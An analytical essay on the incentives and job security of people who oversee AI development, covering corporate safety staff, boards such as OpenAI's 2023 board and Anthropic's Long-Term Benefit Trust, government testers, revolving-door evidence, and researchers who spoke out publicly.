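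The German rule has survived a challenge in court. In 2018, the engineering company Leistritz dismissed its head of legal affairs, who was also its data protection officer, because it wanted to hire an outside firm for the work. The European Court of Justice decided in 2022 that a country may protect officers more strictly than the GDPR does, as long as organisations can still remove one who is no longer qualified or doesn't do the job. Germany's highest labour court then ruled the dismissal invalid, four years after it happened, so even strong protection can take years to enforce against a determined employer.

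The GDPR is also meant to keep officers from judging their own work. In 2020, the Belgian regulator fined the telecoms company Proximus €50,000 because its data protection officer also ran its compliance, risk management and audit departments. Many AI safety researchers have a similar conflict, since they help train the models whose safety they assess.

It's less clear how candid the officers are. European regulators questioned organisations and their officers in 2023 and received more than 17,000 replies. Most officers said nobody instructed them how to do their job, which is encouraging, but an officer under pressure may not admit it to a regulator, particularly if her employer helps fill in the form. The regulators also found that some officers had too few resources and some didn't report to top management. An officer who keeps her job but has no time or staff to investigate won't have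 much to report.

### Boeing's certification staff

Some Boeing employees certify parts of its aircraft for the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Their position is more like that of AI safety staff, because they judge the product their employer wants to sell, and a delay can cost the company a lot of money. In 2020, after the 737 MAX crashes, Congress passed a law that gave the FAA more control over who does this work and made it an offence for supervisors to interfere with it. Boeing then changed how it managed these employees.

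The same law set up an expert panel, which published its review of Boeing's safety culture in February 2024. The panel found that the reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation, but had not removed them. Boeing could still punish an inconvenient employee through her salary or her place in the ranking that decides who is laid off first. This doesn't show that managers were using these opportunities. But an employee who knows that her manager could punish her may be careful anyway, like the judges who worried about elections they were almost certain to win.

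AI companies have even more ways to do this, because they can give an employee new shares every year. Suppose a researcher normally receives $500,000 in new shares annually, but gets $200,000 after an awkward report. She keeps her job and her salary, and the company can say that her work wasn't as good that year, but she has lost $300,000, as much as the employee in the simple model lost from retaliation.

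A company could make it harder to retaliate against safety staff by setting their pay and new shares by a fixed formula, or by giving the decision to someone who has no responsibility for releasing models. It would have to treat layoffs the same way, since a reorganisation is an easy way to remove a whole team. But good safety researchers would then no longer earn much more than mediocre ones, and some of the best might leave for teams where they could.

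In the European Union, a large bank can't remove its head of risk management without prior approval from the part of the board that supervises the executives. An AI company could adopt the same rule now for its head of safety and extend it to senior researchers who sign off on releases. Executives would then have to justify dismissing someone who had criticised them to the supervising directors beforehand. It is unclear whether OpenAI's executives did this. The strength of the protection would depend on the directors' willingness to refuse.

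## Board members and trustees

Directors can protect safety staff from executives only if they are willing to disagree with those executives. In many companies, the chief executive influences who joins the board and controls much of the information it receives. A director who repeatedly opposes the chief executive may not be nominated for another term.

### What counts as independence

American stock exchanges require most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. On Nasdaq, where Anthropic listed in November, a director is not independent if in the past three years she has worked for the company or received more than $120,000 from it in any twelve months, excluding her director's fees. She is also disqualified if a close relative is an executive of the company or if she runs a business that gets a large part of its revenue from it. Even if she passes these tests, the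 board must determine that nothing else would interfere with her judgment.

Under Nasdaq's rules, a director can own shares in the company and still count as independent. Auditors may not own any shares in a client, but Nasdaq's rules are meant to protect shareholders from managers, and a director who owns shares has the same financial interest as other shareholders. The British governance code is stricter and treats share options, links to a large shareholder, or more than nine years on the board as signs that a director may not be independent.

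A director who meets every test of independence may still have a lot to lose. Companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, pay directors over $300,000 a year on average, usually more than half of it in shares. A retired billionaire would hardly notice the money, but it could more than double a professor's income.

The American rules also ignore most friendships. In *It Pays to Have Friends* (2009), Hwang and Kim examined the boards of America's hundred largest companies and counted social ties such as a shared home region or university. By the usual definition, 87% of the boards were independent, but only 62% were if social ties counted too. The boards that were independent by both measures paid their chief executives less, and those executives' jobs depended more on the company's performance.

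A company can also choose independent directors who already admire it. *Hiring Cheerleaders* (Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy, 2012) studied stock analysts who joined the boards of companies they had covered. Buy recommendations had made up 82% of these analysts' recommendations, compared with 57% of other analysts'. Such directors are probably sincere, so giving them more secure seats wouldn't make them more critical.

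### When directors object

Directors rarely disagree openly with the chief executive. *What Do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2013) draws on the board minutes of eleven Israeli companies in which the government owned a large stake. Managers presented the directors with a single option on 99% of the issues, and the directors disagreed with the chief executive on 2.5%. The directors may have been timid, or the chief executives may have proposed only what they knew the board would accept.

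In *Co-opted Boards* (2014), Coles, Daniel and Naveen looked for signs of timidity on the boards of large American companies by measuring the share of directors who had joined after the chief executive took office. As that share rose, boards paid the chief executive more and became less likely to replace one whose company was doing badly. Independent directors who had joined after the chief executive behaved as if they weren't independent. These results are unlikely to arise only because successful chief executives stay long enough to see most of the board replaced, since the researchers controlled for time in office.

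Career concerns can also lead directors to dissent. *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (Jiang, Wan and Zhao, 2016) uses Chinese records of individual directors' votes from 2004 to 2012. It compares directors on the same board voting on the same proposals, so differences between companies can't explain the results. Directors with more of their careers ahead of them, or more of a reputation to protect, were more likely to dissent. Dissenters later had more seats on other boards and a lower risk of punishment by regulators.

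However, *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?* found that vigilant directors in China tended to lose board seats, even though investors seemed to value their work. It suggests that some companies prefer lax directors because they are easier to manage. The two studies disagree about whether managers' or investors' preferences prevail. Either way, candour can help a director's reputation only if people other than the managers hear about it. Votes on whether to release an AI model are normally confidential, so a director who opposed a release might annoy the executives without impressing anyone else. Publishing such votes after a delay could let outsiders see who had objected.

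### OpenAI in November 2023

In November 2023, a non-profit board of six controlled OpenAI. Three members worked there: Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy. OpenAI said that its independent directors held no equity, while Sutskever held some.

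On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. Their public explanation was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Unlike Sutskever, the three outsiders had no shares to lose, but their board seats were less secure. Toner had recently co-written a paper that compared OpenAI's caution unfavourably with Anthropic's. By her account, Altman then misled other directors to try to push her off the board.

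Sutskever had the most to lose, with a job and shares at OpenAI and colleagues he saw every day. In a deposition in October 2025, he testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but had waited until a majority of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. He then sent the outside directors a 52-page memo that was set to disappear. The simple model of speaking up would predict this delay, because his possible loss had probably changed little over the year while his chance of being heard had improved.

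The decision lasted five days. On 20 November, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new laboratory. Fan and Nguyen (2025) recount in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* that nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter that day threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and wrote publicly that he regretted his part in the board's actions.

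By 22 November, Altman was chief executive again. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats, while D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers. Taylor, whom staff had requested by name in their letter, became chairman. Altman did not rejoin the board until March 2024.

The staff also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its valuation early that year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead after he returned. An employee who hoped to sell $1 million in shares had an obvious reason to sign, but she may also have liked Altman, distrusted a board that hardly explained itself, or not wanted to be one of the thirty or so people who refused. Microsoft had offered to match employees' pay, so they risked little by threatening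 to leave. It would be useful to know whether recent recruits, who had few shares to sell, were slower to sign.

These events may show that the directors were free to judge but couldn't keep their decision from being reversed. The claim about free judgment fits the three outsiders fairly well, since none of them publicly recanted, but the one director with shares and a job at OpenAI changed sides within three days. Four people are too few to tell whether money made the difference. D'Angelo also had a business interest of another kind, because Quora sold access to chatbots, including OpenAI's.

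The second half is also true, but the directors were partly responsible. They never told the staff in any detail what Altman had been less than candid about. They may have wanted to protect their sources, or followed legal advice. Still, they needed the staff and Microsoft to accept the decision and gave them very little reason to. More job security for the directors would not have helped with that.

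The case is also weaker evidence about AI safety than its reputation suggests. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that an independent review found the dismissal was caused by a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about safety. A board that tried to stop a dangerous model might get more support from safety-minded employees than this one did, or less if employees stood to make a lot of money from the model.

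### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic tries to avoid a co-opted board by letting outsiders choose most of the directors. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven, although one of those seats needs additional approval, and the co-founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, which is enough to decide the other three. The trustees are not allowed to hold Anthropic stock directly.

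A trustee who owns no shares can still have an indirect financial interest. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and that Anthropic has put about 5% of the company, worth roughly $70 billion at the offer price, into a fund for public benefit. The trust's chair runs a global health charity, and another trustee runs a think tank. There is no sign that the prospect of donations to their organizations has influenced either trustee, but a ban on owning shares wouldn't prevent such influence.

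The trust has five seats, one of which was empty when the company filed its prospectus. Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote after notifying the board's nominating committee. Trustees serve one-year terms and can be reappointed without limit. A year is very short compared with a judge's term, but the company's executives don't decide who stays. If Hamilton was right that people try to please whoever reappoints them, a trustee will mostly try to please the other trustees. A fixed fee gives a trustee no stake in the share price, but if she depends on the fee, she has a reason to avoid quarrelling with the colleagues who vote on her next term.

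The founders helped to select the first trustees, and KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts companies where one shareholder controls the election of the board. Anthropic qualifies for this exemption because of the trust's power over the board, so a body meant to be independent of the founders has made it easier for one of them to join the committee. Cohen and colleagues found that companies that appointed flattering analysts were more likely to have managers involved in nominations.

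Trustees' power also matters only if they use it. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust had become a majority of the board. By early October, one of the trust's four seats was vacant. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the blogger loops (2026) points out that this left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, and that the chief executive could break a tie. That was under the charter in force before the listing, but it shows how a vacancy could undo a majority without anyone removing a director.

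*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the company's IPO filing gives trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. If they thought a model was too dangerous to release, they could advise the board or replace its directors, but the model might be on sale by then. The board's safety and risk committee consists of two directors the trust chose, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. The people closest to a release generally have the largest stakes. If the share price fell by 2%, Dario Amodei would lose about $400 million on paper, or $80 million if he had already given away 80% of his shares.

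It is harder to say how secure the trust itself is. A Yale law professor and two lawyers at Wilson Sonsini, a firm that represents Anthropic, described its original terms in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). A supermajority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, which the lawyers considered a safeguard for investors. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that such terms could leave the trustees with little real power. That would depend on the size of the required supermajority and how many shares belonged to people who wanted the trust gone.

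By October 2026, the company's charter contained no way for shareholders to override the trust, so loops concluded that any such mechanism had to be in the separate trust agreement, which was not public at the time. The listing then created new classes of shares, including one for employees other than the founders that lets them vote only on certain matters.

If Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic's founders and employees can overrule the trust together, public shareholders can't abolish it to get higher profits, and neither can the founders alone. But the people who could overrule it are much like those who restored Altman in 2023, a popular leadership and a staff with a lot of money in company shares. Anthropic's employees could do it by voting, without having to threaten to resign as OpenAI's did.

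The founders' 50.1% vote lasts until fewer than three of the seven have remained in their joint company for 90 days. If a majority of them can't agree on how to cast it, it generally follows the votes of ordinary shareholders. Once the founders lose this vote, directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third up for election each year. This will make it harder for shareholders to replace the board quickly after a costly safety decision.

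### OpenAI's board now

OpenAI's non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has more formal power than Anthropic's trust. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, it appoints and can remove every director of the commercial company. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds.

| | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI's Foundation |
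|---|---|---|
| Stake in the share price | None | Owns 26% of the company |
| Who chooses its members | Existing trustees | Existing directors |
| Power over the company's board | Elects four of seven directors | Appoints and removes all directors |
| Power over a release | Indirect, through directors | Its safety committee can halt one |

The OpenAI Foundation's stake in the company was worth about $130 billion when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. A 2% fall in the share price would have left the Foundation with $2.6 billion less for charity. Its directors would not lose that money themselves, but they may care about it as much as an employee who plans to donate her shares would care about their value.

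Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board, so replacing that board would mean removing themselves. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks it is hard for such people not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits". Two directors are more detached from the company. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends meetings of the company's board but has no vote there. Christiano was also one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust.

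The committee can only stop a release if it learns about the danger in time. A group of OpenAI staff assesses each model's risks, and Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee therefore depends on candour from employees whom the company can dismiss. Toner has said that the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT in 2022 from Twitter, when a right to halt releases would have been of little use.

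### Should directors own shares?

Many experts on corporate governance would consider it a mistake for directors to own no shares in their company. A director who gains nothing when the company does well may not read the board papers or argue with the chief executive. Many American companies therefore require directors to hold a minimum amount of stock. Bhagat and Bolton (2008), in *Corporate Governance and Firm Performance*, found that companies whose directors owned more stock were more profitable and more likely to replace managers after poor results. The directors may have bought more shares because the companies were already well run, but that wouldn't easily explain why they were more likely to replace failing managers.

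Enron's directors received about $350,000 each in 2000, much of it in stock and options, but this did not make them vigilant. They had approved the partnerships that helped hide the company's debts. *Audit Committee Incentive Compensation and Accounting Restatements* (2008) found that companies were more likely to have to correct their accounts if they had given stock options to the directors who supervised the audit. Perhaps owning shares makes directors stricter about waste, which lowers the share price, but more tolerant of flattering accounts, which raise it for a while.

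Safety differs from waste because much of the harm could fall on people who own no shares. Suppose a release would add $30 billion to a company's value but has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. The disaster would destroy the company, worth $1.5 trillion, and do $10 trillion of damage to everyone else. The shareholders' expected loss is $15 billion, which is less than their $30 billion gain, but everyone else's expected loss is $100 billion. A director who cared only about her shares would approve the release even if she fully understood the risk. Making her hold the shares for ten years would discourage her from chasing a quick profit, but it wouldn't make her count the harm to outsiders.

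Directors could have other reasons to take the job seriously, such as a fee that pays for several days of work a month, or a public record of how they voted. Legislators could also penalise them for missing serious problems, as China did when it sharply raised the fines for directors who fail to detect false accounts. Yang reports in *The Economics of Independent Director Exit and Voice* that more directors then resigned, especially those with more reputation to lose and those at companies where false accounts were more likely. Many had voted against proposals on financial reporting before leaving. An AI company could likewise lose its most careful directors just when it needed them, though a resignation would warn outsiders if the director were free to explain it.

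## Regulators: political removal and the next job

Regulators don't face most of the pressures that safety staff and directors do. But politicians may dismiss a regulator over an unwelcome judgment, and an AI company may later offer her a much better-paid job. Even if she is protected from dismissal, the prospect of that job could still influence her judgment.

### Removal for cause

For about a century, American law gave the heads of many regulatory agencies some job security, though less than federal judges, who can serve for life. Congress gave them fixed terms, seven years at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and let the president remove them early only for cause, which usually meant "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". A fixed term offers little security without for-cause protection, which itself helps less when the term is short because the regulator soon needs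 to be reappointed.

In March 2025, President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, without alleging any of these failings. According to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), the administration told her only that keeping her on was "inconsistent" with its priorities. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the dismissal was lawful. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains the majority's reasoning: the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove the officers who exercise it. The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent, and the president can now probably remove members of dozens of similar commissions without cause. On the same day, the Court let the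 governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, keep their protection against such removal because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition".

A reasonable argument for letting presidents remove regulators is that voters can't do it themselves, so if the president can't either, nobody answers to voters for a regulator's terrible decision. But this argument supports control over what regulators decide more strongly than control over what they report. A president could keep the power to overrule a finding that a model is dangerous without having the power to fire the person who made it.

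Congress might be able to use that distinction to protect the head of an AI agency from removal. The Court counted issuing binding rules, judging cases and suing companies as executive power, so the head of an agency that could block a model's release would almost certainly be removable at will. A new agency also couldn't appeal to a long history, as the Federal Reserve did. An office that only tested models and published the results would have a better claim to protection, but still an uncertain one, because the Court didn't define the limits of executive power.

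The Congressional Research Service lists other options for Congress, such as requiring a minimum number of commissioners to be present, or a supermajority that needs at least one vote from the president's opponents. These rules make it harder for a president to use an agency, but a president who wanted no AI oversight could exploit them by dismissing enough commissioners to leave the agency unable to act.

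Kalkar and colleagues suggest it may be wise to shield the body that licenses AI evaluators from political shifts, and note that it needn't belong to the government. Private status alone may not protect it, though. The non-profit that inspects American audit firms is formally private, but the SEC appoints its board, and the board's chair resigned in July 2025 at the request of the SEC's new chairman.

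The ruling concerns the president's powers, so it doesn't stop states from protecting their own regulators. That could matter in California, where a state agency will approve organisations that verify AI systems under a law passed in September 2026. Two proposals in Congress would give a similar licensing role to the Commerce Department or its testing office, whose leaders the president can replace.

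### How secure government testers are

The heads of the main government bodies that test or supervise advanced models lack the protection FTC commissioners used to have. Their staff are more secure, to varying degrees.

| | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | UK AI Security Institute | European AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of | Commerce Department | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | European Commission |
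| Protection for staff | Career staff can appeal against dismissal, but generally only after probation | Employment law, and a civil service that stays on when governments change | A formal procedure before dismissal for permanent officials; many technical specialists have temporary contracts |
| What politicians can still do | Replace the director at will | Change the institute's remit or budget | Decline to act on the office's findings |

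CAISI has changed leaders often. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after the change of president. In April 2026, Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, lasted four days. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed him out over his ties to Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its technology without restrictions. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), a Commerce Department official gave a milder account, thanking Burns for his willingness to serve and saying the department had decided to move in a different direction.

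Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Mills reports that the department described the appointment as temporary from the start. Fall's next employer was a Washington think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, rather than an AI company. CSIS (2026) announced the hire in October.

None of these departures followed a publicly known dispute over a test result, so they are weak evidence that the administration punishes candour. Burns was in the job too briefly to judge much. But if he lost it because of his ties to Anthropic, his successors have reason to be careful about praising the company. Candour includes reporting favourable findings, and a director who found Anthropic's model safer than its competitors' might hesitate to say so while the defense secretary was calling the company a national security risk.

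A conflict-of-interest rule might also have kept Burns, who had recently worked at Anthropic, away from its models. But he could have read such a rule before taking the job, and it would have applied equally to former employees of every AI company.

Politicians can also limit what testers tell the public without removing anyone. According to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), officials told CAISI in June to stop publishing its evaluations, after it had published more than 40, and moved the work towards a classified process. The Standing is an anonymous website, so its account needs confirmation. If it is correct, testers can still be candid with the officials who read their reports, but outsiders can't tell whether those officials ignored a warning.

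Job protection that starts only after probation leaves out many of the ordinary staff at a new testing office, which consists largely of recent recruits. In early 2025, the Trump administration dismissed thousands of federal employees who were still on probation, including dozens at the standards agency that houses CAISI. It did this to cut staff, not in response to anyone's findings. *Slaughter* also casts some doubt on the protection of career civil servants, though the Court did not settle that question.

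Testers at Britain's AI Security Institute can claim unfair dismissal after two years in the job, and from January 2027 they will need only six months. However, no Act of Parliament guarantees the institute's independence, and ministers can change what it investigates. In February 2025, they changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A tester who worked on those subjects could have kept her job but lost the chance to report on them.

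Permanent officials at the European AI Office are probably the most secure of these testers. But the office is part of the Commission, whose political leaders make the final decisions. Even if job security led an official to report candidly that an American developer had broken the law, the commissioners could still decide that a fine would cause too much trouble with Washington.

### Leniency or toughness

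Economists have made two opposite predictions about how a regulator behaves if she hopes to work in the industry. One is that she might be lenient, to please a future employer. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, point out that this doesn't require a deal, because she can draw her own conclusions from whom companies have hired before. Without an agreement like the one behind a bribe, there may be nothing for a whistleblower to expose.

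A regulator who wants an industry job might instead be tough if companies hire regulators for their expertise, because finding serious violations would be the best way to show her skill. Someone who expects to stay in government for life has less reason to impress outsiders and might not work as hard.

The evidence on SEC lawyers mostly supports the prediction of toughness. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (2014, published in a journal in 2015), deHaan, Koh and colleagues traced the careers of 336 trial lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounts between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the study, 31% had left for private law firms and 58% were still at the SEC. They judged toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the lawyer charged the chief executive.

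SEC lawyers who left for firms that often defended clients against the agency had been tougher on all three measures. Compared with the cases of lawyers who joined a typical firm, the cases of those who joined a firm at the 75th percentile for this kind of work had 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive. Lawyers based in Washington and those who joined firms with many former SEC staff showed some signs of leniency, but only on some measures.

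The researchers could study only cases the SEC had brought. A lawyer who wanted to help a company might have dropped the investigation before filing charges, and the data would not show that leniency.

The best lawyers may also have won the biggest cases and got the best offers without the prospect of an offer changing anyone's behaviour. *The Job Rating Game* (Kempf 2019) comes closer to separating ability from incentives. It covers 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's and 24,406 of their ratings, mostly of packages of loans that banks had put together. Kempf measured accuracy by how much a separate team at Moody's later corrected each rating. More accurate analysts were more likely to get jobs at the investment banks. When conditions in the job market improved an analyst's chances of such a job by one standard deviation, her ratings became 38% to 44% more accurate. Since Kempf compared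 each analyst with herself, differences in ability can't easily explain this.

But Kempf also found that analysts who were generous to a particular bank were more likely to get a job at that bank. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) compared analysts' ratings with those of other agencies and found a similar pattern. Analysts who later joined a company they rated had inflated its rating before they moved, but not the ratings of other companies. The inflation was modest, about a tenth of a standard deviation.

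The strongest evidence of leniency comes from patent examiners. They decide whether an invention deserves a patent, and many leave for law firms that file applications for inventors. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) matched over a million applications with the examiners who handled them. The patent office assigns applications more or less at random within each technical field, so examiners could not simply pick good applications from their favourite firms.

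Patent examiners' grant rates were 12.6% to 17.6% higher (8.5 to 11.9 percentage points) for firms that later hired them. Their grant rates were also 6.2% to 11% higher for other firms in the same postal district as their future employer, presumably because they wanted to work in that area and didn't know which firm would have a vacancy. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners. Later patents cited the ones granted to future employers 21% to 27% less often, which suggests that the examiners had approved weaker inventions.

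### Why the studies disagree

The two studies conflict less than they seem to because they made different comparisons. deHaan and colleagues mainly asked whether lawyers who left had been tougher overall, while Tabakovic and Wollmann asked whether the same examiner treated her future employer differently from everyone else. An official can be tougher than her colleagues overall and still be lenient toward the company that later hires her.

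Suppose an evaluator examines ten companies, each with ten serious faults. To impress the industry, she works hard and reports eight faults at nine of the companies, but she reports only five at the one she most wants to join. A colleague with no plans to leave reports seven at every company. The ambitious evaluator reports 77 of the 100 faults and her colleague reports 70, so a researcher comparing averages would conclude that the revolving door improves oversight, while one examining how she treated her future employer would conclude that the revolving door corrupts oversight. Kempf found both effects in the same group of analysts, so this explanation has some empirical support.

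The kind of employer also matters. The SEC's lawyers moved to law firms that defend companies, not to the companies themselves. A tough SEC brings these firms business, because companies that fear enforcement hire lawyers. An AI developer has no comparable reason to welcome a damaging report about its own model.

### The market for AI experts

The ten-company example is too optimistic for AI because only a handful of companies develop the most advanced models. A government tester who examines all of them is judging nearly every employer that would pay her the most. If she wants to keep all those options open, she may not be able to be tough on any of them.

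The pay gap is also much larger for AI regulators than for patent examiners. Patent examiners earn roughly $75,000 to $104,000 after two years, and those with a law degree could start at up to $160,000 in a private firm. Tabakovic and Wollmann think this relatively narrow gap makes their estimate lower than it would be in many other fields. Anthropic spends about as much on an average employee in a month as an examiner earns in a year.

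The AI boom adds to the problem. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi found in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* that more bank regulators leave for the private sector when the industry is doing well. If AI follows the same pattern, governments will lose the most testers when AI companies are growing fastest, and the testers who stay will get their most tempting offers at the same time.

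Safety teams at AI companies want to hire people who are good at finding dangerous behaviour. A government tester who discovers a serious flaw and tells the developer privately may improve her chances of a job there. Publishing the same flaw could delay a release and annoy the executives. So the hope of a job might lead testers to report flaws fully to developers but soften what they publish. Nobody seems to have tested this, but a government could do so by comparing what its testers told developers with what they published, and seeing who later joined the industry.

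So far, few people are publicly known to have moved from government AI testing to the industry. Paul Christiano, now on the OpenAI Foundation's board, once headed safety at CAISI's predecessor. There is no sign that the prospect of such a move influenced his work there, and one case would be weak evidence either way.

### Joe Benton's move to METR

People also leave AI companies to become outside overseers. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 and announced soon afterwards that he would join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety. He doubts that governments will be willing to slow progress while outsiders can't see what the companies are doing, and he hopes METR can show that independent checks are possible.

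Benton's inside knowledge of Anthropic should make him better than most evaluators at noticing what is missing from its safety reports. People usually worry that someone like him will go easy on former colleagues. He writes warmly about them, but he also thinks it is partly luck that Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. An evaluator who believes that the companies are endangering everybody could also be too quick to find a model dangerous. deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private firms and other SEC lawyers, which is mildly reassuring, though that part of their study was small.

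Benton's move is also a counterexample to the idea that leniency always helps an overseer get the next job. An organisation like METR needs people who will report bad news, so a public record of frankness should help an applicant. If there were more well-funded jobs of this kind, overseers who annoyed the AI companies would have somewhere else to go. But Benton is only one person, and his reasons for leaving may not be strong enough to persuade most employees with valuable shares.

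### What each remedy does to recruitment

A cooling-off period makes a regulator wait before taking certain jobs. This weakens the link between a favour and its reward, but the regulator can still collect the reward after the wait. The restrictions can also be narrow. When Robert Khuzami, the SEC's head of enforcement, joined a law firm, he could not represent its clients before the SEC for a year. But POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* notes that he could still advise them behind the scenes.

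Stricter rules deter more recruits. At Anthropic's average cost per employee, a year outside the industry means giving up about $1.3 million, less whatever the person earns elsewhere, and many researchers would refuse a government job on those terms. Kempf expects a broad ban to reduce analysts' effort more than one limited to companies they have recently rated. For a tester who has examined every leading developer's models, the limited ban would be almost as broad as a general one. It might be better to apply the ban only to people who led an evaluation or signed its conclusions, and to pay them while they wait. A waiting period in the other direction would have kept Benton out of METR for months or years, which seems a serious drawback when evaluators are so scarce.

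Recusal, where an official stays out of decisions about a company she has ties to, hurts recruitment less because it doesn't stop anyone from taking the job. But it can leave too few people to make the decision. POGO's *SEC Recusals Highlight Revolving Door Dangers* describes a settlement with the bank JPMorgan in which two of the SEC's five commissioners stayed out because they had done legal work for the bank. The other three approved it two to one. A small AI testing team might lose the only person who understands a company's systems. Recusal works better for past employers than for future ones, since an official may not know where she will work next, or may not want to admit it.

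American officials generally may not work on matters that affect the value of their own shares. When the government requires them to sell, they can postpone the tax on their gains by putting the money into broad funds or government bonds. This can make a real difference to recruitment, because a researcher whose $10 million in shares had cost her almost nothing might otherwise owe more than $2 million in federal tax. Selling removes the stake she already has, but she can still hope for shares from her next employer.

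Higher public pay is the only one of these remedies that directly attracts recruits, and it also gives them less reason to leave. Matching industry pay is probably unrealistic, since paying 100 technical staff what Anthropic spends on its average employee would cost about $130 million a year, well over the British institute's whole budget. But a government doesn't have to match it to keep people who like the work. The British institute already pays its technical staff far more than ordinary civil servants earn.

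These remedies can also make a regulator more afraid of politicians. A tester who could take a $1 million job next month can risk annoying a minister. If a long cooling-off period rules out that job and the government raises her salary to compensate, she depends much more on the people who can dismiss her. Restrictions on the next job are therefore safer for permanent officials in Brussels than for CAISI's directors, one of whom lost the post within a week.

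## Whether security is necessary, and what it costs

None of the three main groups of AI overseers outside government has job security close to a judge's tenure, yet some overseers in these groups have been very frank. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone, two colleagues who still worked there backed him within a day.

### Speaking without protection

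Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), wrote that he personally thought there was a more than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*). Samuel Marks, who leads another of the company's safety teams, wrote that senior employees were generally more worried than junior ones. Marks said he was posting in a personal capacity (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

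At the time, Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Hubinger still had a job to lose, which makes him a better counterexample than Coxon to the claim that overseers never speak frankly without security. Neither he nor Marks is known to have suffered for speaking frankly.

But Hubinger may have been fairly secure in practice. Few people can do his job, and other employers would gladly hire him. Dismissing the head of alignment for saying that alignment was unsolved would have looked terrible just before a stock market listing. In the simple model of speaking up, these facts lower the chance of retaliation but do less to reduce the loss if it happens, because a dismissed employee can quickly find another job but still forfeits any unvested shares.

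The protection that comes from scarce skills may not last either. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) quotes a CNN interview with a researcher who had recently left a leading AI company. The researcher expects staff to lose bargaining power as AI learns to improve itself, because models will be able to replace many of them. Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. A safety researcher who is indispensable to the company today might not be in three years, when its models could be much more dangerous. If she wants a contract that protects her then, she should probably negotiate it now.

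### General warnings and specific findings

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and advance faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing this down. Willison (2026) reports that 1,324 people had signed it by early August.

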